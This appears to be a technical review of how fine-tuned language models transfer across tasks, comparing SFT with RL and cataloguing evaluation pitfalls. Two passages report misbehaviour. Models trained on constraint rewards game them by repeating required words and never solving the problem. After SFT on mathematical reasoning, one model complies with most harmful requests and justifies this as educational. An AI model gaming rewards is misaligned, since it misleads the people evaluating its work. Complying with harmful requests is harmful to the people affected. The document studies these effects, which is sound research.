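| Model and dataset | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 61.8 → 63.5 | 47.5 → 55.2 | 48.8 → 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 61.3 → 64.9 | 55.4 → 52.8 | 53 → 51.2 |
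| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 51.4 → 54.7 | 18.7 → 28.5 | 41.7 → 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 51.2 → 56.3 | 32.4 → 29.4 | 50.9 → 48.4 |

In all four cases, MMLU scores improved and IFEval scores fell. Models trained on data chosen by four other selection methods also scored lower on IFEval every time than models trained on the full dataset, so the drop doesn't depend on Han and Huang's formula. They conclude that instruction following needs broad coverage, while performance on knowledge benchmarks depends more on the quality of the examples.

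That is plausible, and it fits Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, in which varied constraints helped. But training on a tenth of the data for the same three passes also means about a tenth as many weight updates. The base models already had most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so the smaller set may have led to higher MMLU scores than the full set by disturbing less of it. IFEval tests a habit that base models mostly lack, and they may simply have learned less of it in the shorter training. Training a model on a random tenth of the data and testing it on IFEval would help separate the effect of selection from that of quantity.

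### Wrong format, lost ability or ignored request?

Suppose the payroll company trains a model to label tickets and later uses it to draft replies. If the model answers "urgent", it is still labelling tickets. A correct reply of only six words would suggest that the training has specialised it in short answers. If it writes a fluent reply that gets the rules on bank transfers wrong, it may have lost knowledge it had before the training. A benchmark could give all three replies the same low score, although each problem needs a different fix.

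The clearest case of a model not doing the task in its prompt comes from Yang and colleagues, whose classifiers wrote labels when asked for summaries. A small change to the prompt got one of them to summarise again, so it had kept at least some of that ability. In such cases, changing the prompt is an easier first step than retraining.

The runs on IFTrain show a model specialising in a format. Goldstein and colleagues found that the median length of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Some answers consisted only of the words the prompt had told the model to include. Pyatkin and colleagues give a similar example. Asked to work out a flower shop's most profitable price and include certain words in its answer, a model repeated the words over and over and never attempted the problem.

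Other scores suggest that these models had lost little knowledge. After the same kind of training, Tülu 3's score fell by only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MMLU. But on AlpacaEval, which compares the overall quality of chat answers, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

The cause was a reward that counted only constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model's rating of the whole answer, which brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6. But the IFBench score was then only 30%, so most of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared, although this run was also shorter than most. LIFT-Train includes the required content in its reward, and answers did not get shorter. The same was true of a version without outlines, whose prompts are more like IFTrain's. The topics still differed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward.

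Forgetting is harder to prove, because a low score does not show that the knowledge has gone. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that do machine learning research, one agent had to improve the IFEval score of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B. It could pick up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, which included data made for instruction following. Over 15 rounds, no selection beat the original score of 47.3%, and the agent came closest by training on eight examples for a single step. In its notes, the agent attributed the failure to forgetting, caused by training settings that were too aggressive for a small model that already followed instructions well, but it did not test other settings.

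### Protecting abilities the source leaves out

The usual remedy is to include some training data for the other tasks the model should still be able to do. In the agent experiments, this reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Llama's initial SFT had covered WebShop, and its success there fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after training on Sokoban. The researchers repeated the experiments with a version that had skipped the initial SFT and had only a little RL practice in WebShop, and its success fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The WebShop runs used for SFT were the model's own attempts, both successful and failed, so protection did not require expert demonstrations.

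The effect reversed on Sokoban, which was not part of that SFT. After RL in WebShop, the version without SFT scored about the same on Sokoban (12.5% before, 12.8% after), while the version with SFT dropped from 14.1% to 9.0%. SFT on other environments seems to have made Sokoban performance easier to lose during later RL.

An older study of much smaller models found that the training mixture has to match the target in both task and domain. In *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) trained models with fewer than 500 million parameters on 40 dialogue tasks and tested them on others. For one model, the dialogue training raised accuracy on unseen classification tasks by 20.4 points, compared with 14.5 points for a general mixture from many domains. The general mixture did little for most tasks that required writing, because it contained almost none. It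 did contain summarising, and on that task it beat all the dialogue training.

Sometimes the only available training data is a large, uneven pool, and adding more from elsewhere is impractical. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, choose examples from such a pool so as to limit side effects. Besides a few examples of the target task, the user supplies reference prompts on which the model should go on behaving as before. These need no answers, because the method compares the model with its own earlier version. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the change in behaviour on the reference prompts is approximately

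$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly each direction of change affects the model's outputs on those prompts. The method finds the change that most improves the target while keeping $D$ within a budget, then picks the training examples that together come closest to producing it.

With a budget of $D$, the probability of any kind of unwanted output on the reference prompts rises by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average, so a $D$ of 0.02 limits the average rise to 10 percentage points. Jung and colleagues tested the method on code, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and instruction following. They report that it improved target performance about as much as other selection methods did, with less damage to the reference behaviour.

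If the target and the reference prompts depend on the same directions in the weights, the method cannot remove the conflict, and a tight budget also limits what the model can learn. The method also protects only the behaviour that the reference prompts represent. The payroll company could list requests to draft replies, but it would have no guarantee for a use that nobody had thought of when training began.

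## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

Both SFT and RL damaged some abilities in the experiments of the last section, so the choice between them may matter to anyone who wants to reuse a fine-tuned model elsewhere. In the first experiments to compare them, RL transferred much better. This fits a view popular since early 2025, that SFT makes a model memorise its training data while RL teaches it rules that carry over to new tasks. Later experiments removed most of the difference by improving the SFT data or training for longer, but the best SFT data often came from a model already trained with RL.

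### A card game with new rules

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which reads both text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows written directions through a city. It was trained to answer with compass directions and tested on relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model didn't have to infer it.

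Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used equal computation. SFT continued to train the model to copy solutions. RL used PPO and let the model revise its answer after a program had checked it. In a separate test, the researchers kept the rules the same and changed the pictures. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the rows on new direction words, which count correct steps.

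| What changed between training and test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Black suits to red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
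| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL raised the score and further SFT lowered it in every row of the table. When the card values changed, though, RL gained only 3 or 3.5 points, and most of the gap between the two methods came from the decline under SFT. RL's gain also depended on practice at revising. With the same total computation, RL raised the score on the new card values by 0.48 points with one attempt per problem and by 5.99 points with ten.

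In this experiment, RL also needed initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped it, every RL run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule. The experiment therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT.

### From mathematics to other tasks

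Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a larger change of task. They trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions and reasoning generated by the larger Qwen3 32B, keeping only those with the correct final answer. For RL, they used GRPO and based the reward only on the final answer. Each row of the table shows averages over four benchmarks.

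| Benchmarks | Base model (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (coding, science, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (such as following instructions and spotting false statements) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as RL's average on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

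SFT transferred to other reasoning tasks, where it achieved almost three-quarters of RL's gain. Most of SFT's gain came from a planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, while the coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. SFT and RL differed most clearly on non-reasoning tasks such as IFEval, where the score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT but was 70.0% after RL.

Some of the SFT model's score drops look too large to be explained by lost knowledge. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would have scored far higher. The scoring program probably could not extract an answer from most of its responses.

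Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern in more than 20 published models, but the models differ in data and size as well as training method. Their comparison index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics, so it becomes erratic when the mathematics gain is small. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored +741.5 on other reasoning tasks and −250.2 on non-reasoning tasks.

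### Why RL might change a model less

To see why it could matter that RL trains on the model's own answers and SFT usually on someone else's, let $\pi_0$ be a model's distribution of answers to a question before training and $q$ its distribution afterwards. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved:

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

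Suppose the old model is right with probability $p$, and training makes it right every time. Let $\pi_0^{+}$ be the old model's distribution over its correct answers alone. Then $\pi_0(y) = p\,\pi_0^{+}(y)$ for each correct answer, which gives

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log p + D(q \,\|\, \pi_0^{+}).$$

The first term is the least the model must change to become correct. It is 0.69 if the old model was right half the time and 2.3 if it was right a tenth of the time. The second term depends on how the new model writes its correct answers. It is zero if they match the old model's correct answers, and large if the new model copies a teacher whose style the old model rarely produced. RL strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends to keep the second term small, though this isn't guaranteed. The formula covers only the training questions.

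In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forgot more when they learned a new task through SFT than through RL, and that SFT also shifted their output distributions further. They link the forgetting to the size of this shift, and attribute RL's smaller shift to its use of the model's own outputs.

Huan and colleagues measured the shift in their mathematics experiment as KL divergence from the base model, using the SFT model trained without long reasoning. On MATH-500, the divergence was 0.372 after SFT and 0.084 after RL. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training data, it was 0.283 after SFT and 0.019 after RL. In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email. The RL model's answer had 14 tokens that ranked differently in the base model's predictions. The answer from the SFT model trained on long reasoning had 158, including many uses of "wait"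 and "alternatively", words typical of reasoning through a mathematics problem.

A measure of internal change fits the theory less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the average activations of the RL model shifted by 36.9 units and those of the SFT model trained on long reasoning by 38.2, yet their scores were 32 points apart. The other SFT model shifted by 113.7 but scored better than the long-reasoning SFT model. The size of the shift may be a useful warning sign, but a user could not rank these models by it.

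For models that read images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to another cause, the implicit selection of questions. GRPO gains nothing from questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. Someone preparing SFT data could select those questions deliberately.

### Varied prompts and worked steps

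In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that SFT had failed on the card game because every training prompt stated the same rule. A model can then do well in training without using the rule. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

After training on Sokoban with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen solved 98% of familiar puzzles. When the prompt specified the numbers 1 to 4 instead, it solved none. With the new prompt but answers scored by the old words, the success rate was 93%. Qwen could still solve the puzzles but kept using the words instead of the numbers. Llama showed the same pattern in both Sokoban and the card game. Qwen scored only 1% by the old rule in the card game, so failure to follow the new instruction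 does not explain every failure.

They tried two changes to the SFT data. One varied the rule from example to example, with random words for the four moves and different values for the picture cards. The other added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives Qwen's success rates. The RL model had a brief round of SFT on worked answers before GRPO.

| Training | Sokoban, moves as numbers (%) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes (%) | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 (%) | Cards, J = 11, Q = 12, K = 13 (%) | Five cards (%) |
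|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied rules | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked answers | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, worked answers, varied rules | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. The table supports this for renamed moves, but not for the card test that Chu and colleagues used, with values of 11, 12 and 13. That test requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training, and varying the rule raised the score only from 6% to 7%. Worked answers raised it to 86%.

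SFT on worked answers with varied rules beat RL in all five columns. With Llama, RL did better on five cards, 37% to 23%. Llama's RL run on Sokoban solved only 43% of the puzzles it had trained on, against 99% for SFT, so its poor results on new versions are stronger evidence of a failed training run than of poor transfer. For every method, the researchers also chose the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, which somewhat favors each score because the same tests were used for selection.

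Lin and colleagues also added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model, which provides a check on the theory about distance. When the instructions changed, SFT with the penalty did better than ordinary SFT on bare answers, but not as well as SFT with varied prompts. The penalty could also slightly lower scores on familiar and harder problems. If distance were the main cause of the failure, the penalty should have helped more than varying the prompts.

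The hosting company's 5,000 labelled tickets have the same weakness as the original card data, because all use one definition of "urgent". To teach the model to read the definition, the company would have to include tickets labelled under several definitions.

### Longer training, better answers and stronger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the mathematics experiment with the same base model, Qwen3 14B, and the same teacher. They had 20,480 problems with long worked solutions and kept only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the results resembled Huan and colleagues', with large gains in mathematics, small gains on some other reasoning tasks, and losses on IFEval. They then continued training for eight passes, or 640 updates.

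| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After 20 updates (%) | After 640 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

Scores fell sharply and then rose past their starting point. On LiveCodeBench, the average answer grew from 765 tokens to about 22,100 after 40 updates, then shrank to 12,500 by the end as accuracy improved. The early growth suggests that the model at first copied the look of long reasoning without reasoning productively. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that SFT on mathematics badly harms performance on other tasks.

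Longer training has limits. A high learning rate held constant over 16 passes eventually lowered scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

The quality of the answers mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with short human solutions of uneven quality, some of which skipped steps. LiveCodeBench fell to 20.4%, IFEval to 52.8% and even MATH-500 to 74.8%. Training on worked solutions to a simple number game raised MATH-500 to 91.5% and LiveCodeBench to 43.8%, though IFEval fell slightly to 61.3%. The game needs only basic arithmetic, so the model must have learned ways of searching and checking.

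A weak model improves much less from the same data. After 640 updates, Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, though it rose from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro. One of its mathematics answers repeated dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it reached the output limit.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on every reasoning benchmark, including AIME (66.0% against 19.7%). That gap is weak evidence about RL in general, because Huan and colleagues' RL run from the same base model reached 55.7% on AIME. Comparing the two papers' results is rougher, since the data and test settings differ, but it allows a comparison of good SFT with good RL. SFT still leads on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and it improved IFEval by 4.7 points, compared with 0.8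 for RL. On this evidence, the losses after SFT on mathematics came largely from stopping training too soon.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

In most comparisons, SFT trains on one answer per question while RL trains on many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve reasoning benchmarks from other fields. GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem, raised the benchmark average from 33.8 to 43.8.

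The answers for SFT came from the stronger Qwen3 14B, the model that had just been through RL, or a mixture. The first SFT runs used one correct answer per question. Later runs used about 138,000 answers, of which about 98,600 were wrong, to match both the number of answers used in RL and the proportion that were wrong.

| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per question | As many answers as RL |
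|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3 14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The figures from Hou and colleagues support a tie between SFT and RL, although the researchers conclude that SFT can generalise better. The best mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, and they did not repeat any training run. With a second base model, Qwen3 8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

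The first row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. SFT on a stronger model's answers, which is how most people do SFT, still trailed RL by 7 points when the number of answers was matched. One possible reason, based on the formula for KL divergence, is that Qwen3 14B's answers are further from anything the smaller model would have written. Format probably explains part of the gap too. In the experiment with one answer per question, the model trained on Qwen3 14B's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of that model's deficit to RL. RL still leads on the other ten benchmarks, but by much less. The base model averaged 37.5 on them, SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers 41.7, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers 43.2 and RL 44.7.

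Training on wrong answers helped, which seems odd. Two larger models graded a sample of these answers and judged the intermediate steps mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones did not raise the score.

The larger set also shows the model more ways of solving problems. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method in each answer, and it found 138 methods, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. One answer per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight per question covered 132. Answers sampled during the RL run covered 137. To check that the extra computation was not responsible, they also trained for several passes on fewer distinct answers, and the scores on other fields were lower.

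This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues, who found that a model trained for eight passes over 2,560 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% after one pass over 20,480. The results may differ because their model was learning a much longer style of reasoning from a different model, which may take repetition, while answers from a model's own RL-trained version already resemble what the model writes.

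Hou and colleagues also proved a result for a very simple model with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and each test question requires one of them. For large $K$, SFT almost always succeeds if the training answers use the required method with probability at least $1/\log K$, and succeeds at most half the time if that probability is $1/K$ or less. RL succeeds whichever method is required. However, the proof averages RL's reward over all possible answers, which gives RL an advantage it lacks in real training. There, it learns only from the answers it samples, so it can also miss a rare method.

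### Keeping old skills and gaining new ones

An average over many benchmarks can hide whether a model kept an ability or gained one, a distinction that Ren and colleagues emphasise. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the two methods improved planning about equally, from a base score of only 10.7%. They differed mainly in how well they preserved the ability to follow instructions. This fits the theory about distance, since staying close to the starting model preserves its existing abilities but doesn't by itself teach it to plan or write programs.

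As with GURU, some of the apparent new skills may come from base models learning the expected answer format. Instruction-tuned models have less to gain from this and more existing skills that further training could weaken.

RL does not always preserve old skills either. In the agent experiments described earlier, every agent trained by RL got worse in all three unfamiliar environments, and RL on the constraints written for IFBench lowered the quality of chat answers.

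Benchmarks may also miss important changes in behaviour, such as how a model responds to harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their models harmful requests from a safety test. The base version of Qwen3 14B fully complied with 20.0% of them. After SFT on long mathematical reasoning, it fully complied with 53.7%, although its scores on the other benchmarks had improved. It often justified complying in its reasoning, for example by deciding that the information was for educational purposes. When the SFT data contained only the final solutions, the figure was 23.3%. The study did not test whether RL on the same problems has this effect, so it gives no reason to prefer RL on safety grounds.

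### What the training answers cost

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, GRPO generated about 139,000 answers, nearly six times as many as GRPO used in the comparison with GEPA. Ordinary SFT trained on far fewer answers, 15,607 from Qwen3 14B, but each one could take up to 128 attempts to get. The cost of SFT therefore depends on how often the teacher succeeds and how much the teacher costs to use.

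The SFT runs that matched RL did not save compute. Their answers came mostly from the RL-trained model, so they required the RL run and then another 138,000 generated answers, about twice as many in total. Lin and colleagues similarly trained a Qwen3 8B model by RL on each game, then sampled 16 worked answers per question, about 64,000 for Sokoban and 160,000 for the cards. These experiments show that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not how to avoid RL. Ren and colleagues' results are more encouraging for someone with limited compute, because the answers came from an existing model.

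The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, which produces training data close to the model's own style without an RL run. The model first answers the training questions, and researchers keep its correct answers. For questions it gets wrong, the model rewrites the reference solution in its own way.

An advantage of SFT is that its data can be reused across models. Ren and colleagues trained models of several sizes and families on the same 20,480 solutions, which spreads $C_{\text{source}}$ over all the models. An RL run has to generate new answers for each model, because each update depends on the current model's outputs.

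Long reasoning also makes a model more expensive to serve. Ren and colleagues' final model scored 17.6 points higher than the base model on LiveCodeBench, but its answers were 16 times as long on that benchmark and about nine times as long on GPQA-Diamond.

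## What can make a transfer result misleading?

Pushkin and colleagues' mathematics scores showed that the way researchers extract a model's answers can change a score more than the method they are testing does. Such faults can produce a false transfer gain or hide a real one. Some arise on the source task or domain, before any transfer.

### Keeping the luckiest prompt

An optimiser that scores several prompts on the same questions and keeps the best will usually show an improvement, even if the prompts are all equally good. Suppose it tries $k$ prompts that are no better than the seed, on $n$ questions. If the difference from the seed on a single question has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average difference has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of the $k$ averages will be roughly

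$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues applied this formula to their own searches. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GEPA compared nine prompts on 100 validation questions. With $\sigma = 0.181$, the formula gives $0.0181 \times 2.10 = 0.038$, or 3.8 points. The winning prompt gained only 1.3 points on validation, and it scored 0.8 points below the seed prompt on 500 test questions.

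The formula $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ somewhat overestimates the gain expected from luck because it is accurate only for large $k$, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, resample the test answers instead. The exact average for nine independent prompts is 1.49 standard deviations, or 2.7 points, rather than 2.10 standard deviations. This agrees with a simulation by Giummarra and colleagues in which no prompt was really better and the median gain was 2.6 points. A gain of 1.3 points is therefore less than luck alone would usually produce.

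They also tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a file of written advice (a "skill") and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. The table shows the results of all four DeepSeek searches, in points. GEPA's scores combine correctness with format and completed calls.

| Search | Expected from luck (formula) | Exceeded by luck in 5% of simulations | Gain on selection questions | Gain on test questions |
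|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than chance would explain, and it was the only one that held up. GEPA also raised a second model's accuracy on MATH-500, taking Qwen3.8 27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, GEPA kept Qwen's seed prompt.

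A large gain on the selection set does not guarantee a gain on the test set. SkillOpt raised Qwen's F1 on its 100 HotpotQA selection questions from 0.620 to 0.776, but the resulting skill file lowered the test score by 3.2 points. Luck probably does not fully explain a gain of 15.6 points. The starting score was also suspiciously low, since the plain prompt scored 0.82 on the test questions. The edit may have fixed a problem that existed only in the optimiser's set-up.

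Using more questions to select a prompt makes its reported score more accurate, but doesn't always produce a better prompt. Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 unused ones by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. GEPA's validation scores were also inflated. With 16 validation questions, it appeared to gain 38.8 points on a question-classification dataset, but its real gain was 19.2. The real gain was no larger with 256 validation questions, perhaps because testing each candidate on more questions meant GEPA tried far fewer candidates.

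If a gain on the source dataset was only luck, its failure to appear on the target has little to do with the change of dataset. Even a statistically significant gain may depend on the model. Marchenko and Somov studied how prompts affected the group of examples on which a classifier did worst, such as comments in one language. On one dataset, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck alone. On other datasets, four optimised prompts significantly improved results for the group that started out worst. None of these gains held up when the researchers tried the prompts on two other models, and two of the prompts did significant harm.

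### What a guarantee for a prompt covers

Statistical theory can limit how much of a score is due to luck. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, build on a standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound. For a single prompt $p$ tested on $n$ examples, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

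$\hat{R}(p)$ is the error rate on those examples, and $R(p)$ is the error rate on new examples from the same distribution. $P(p)$ is the probability a language model assigned to the prompt without seeing the $n$ examples. If $P$ is uniform over $k$ prompts, then $-\ln P(p) = \ln k$. Apart from the term in $\delta$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln k / (2n)}$, which is the selection-noise formula with $\sigma = 1/2$, the largest standard deviation a right-or-wrong score can have.

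The bound is tighter for prompts to which a language model assigns high probability, and these tend to be short. Madras and colleagues used a related version of the bound, with 150 to 300 examples, to optimise prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8% for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1%, a difference within the margin of error, but its bound was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing.

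So the guarantee is loose even where it applies, and it applies only to new examples from the source. Both $R$ and $\hat{R}$ describe the source distribution. For a target $T$ that differs from the source $S$, the most that holds without further assumptions is

$$R_T(p) \le R_S(p) + d(S,T),$$

where $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labelled examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no labelled examples in common. The hosting company's tickets and the payroll company's tickets hardly overlap, so $d$ is close to 1 and the inequality is useless. The same happens if the two companies receive identical tickets but label them in opposite ways. A prompt could then be right about every ticket at one company and wrong about every ticket at the other. The payroll company could get a meaningful bound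 by testing the prompt on its own tickets, but no number of hosting tickets would provide one.

### Has the model seen the target before?

A target task that the experimenter treats as new may already have been covered in the model's training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between task contamination, where pretraining included a benchmark's training examples, and test-data contamination, where training included the test questions or close copies. A model trained on 10,000 school mathematics problems may solve another by applying patterns learned from them, even if that exact problem is new.

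Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that GPT-3 models and several open models did better on datasets released before the models' training data was collected than on later ones, after allowing for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. These results cast doubt on early zero-shot and few-shot scores, but because the models are now old, the results are little evidence of what current models can do on new tasks.

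Training on the test task can also explain differences between models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data, both leads shrank to about half a point. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions explains this better than memorised answers do, because the rewriting changed only the form of the test.

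Extensive practice at the target task during pretraining can distort a comparison of the three regimes, even when they all use the same model. The zero-shot score starts high, which leaves little room for examples or fine-tuning to improve it. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models gained much more from fine-tuning than newer ones did. A small transfer gain may therefore mean that the model had already learned the task rather than that the source was a poor choice.

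Contamination in current models varies widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models on 20 benchmarks by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Some went on to write out other test questions and their answers word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems and 80% of GSM8K, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. None of the four reproduced any of MATH-500, but this doesn't prove that they had never seen it. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered DeepSeek's average by 1.5 points and ERNIE's from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved ERNIE from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might be able to solve some of the memorised questions anyway.

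For finished models, altered tasks are a better test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports success rates on 89 programming tasks before and after changes to their requirements or starting code. The rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of familiarity with the original tasks in this test.

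Reworded copies are harder to find than exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one equivalent training example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

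Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark. Accuracy didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on them. Similar tests with other benchmarks gave mixed results, though most of the gains stayed within the benchmark whose questions had been reworded. Someone who tested only on the unused half of MuSR would have seen what looked like a large improvement in reasoning.

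### Better answers or a better format?

Training can also raise a score by changing where a model writes its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, asked for a runner's average speed, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL on mathematics, the model gave the same answer but put the letter B inside a box command, as mathematics benchmarks usually require. A scoring script that checked only the box's contents marked the first answer wrong and the second right.

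On 500 ARC questions, that script measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL. Three other scripts scored the same outputs and gave much lower results. Lyu's own script, which accepted an answer in the box or in the text, measured a gain of 9.8 points. Another, which also recognised an option written on its own line, measured a gain of 1.0, and the last measured a loss of 1.8.

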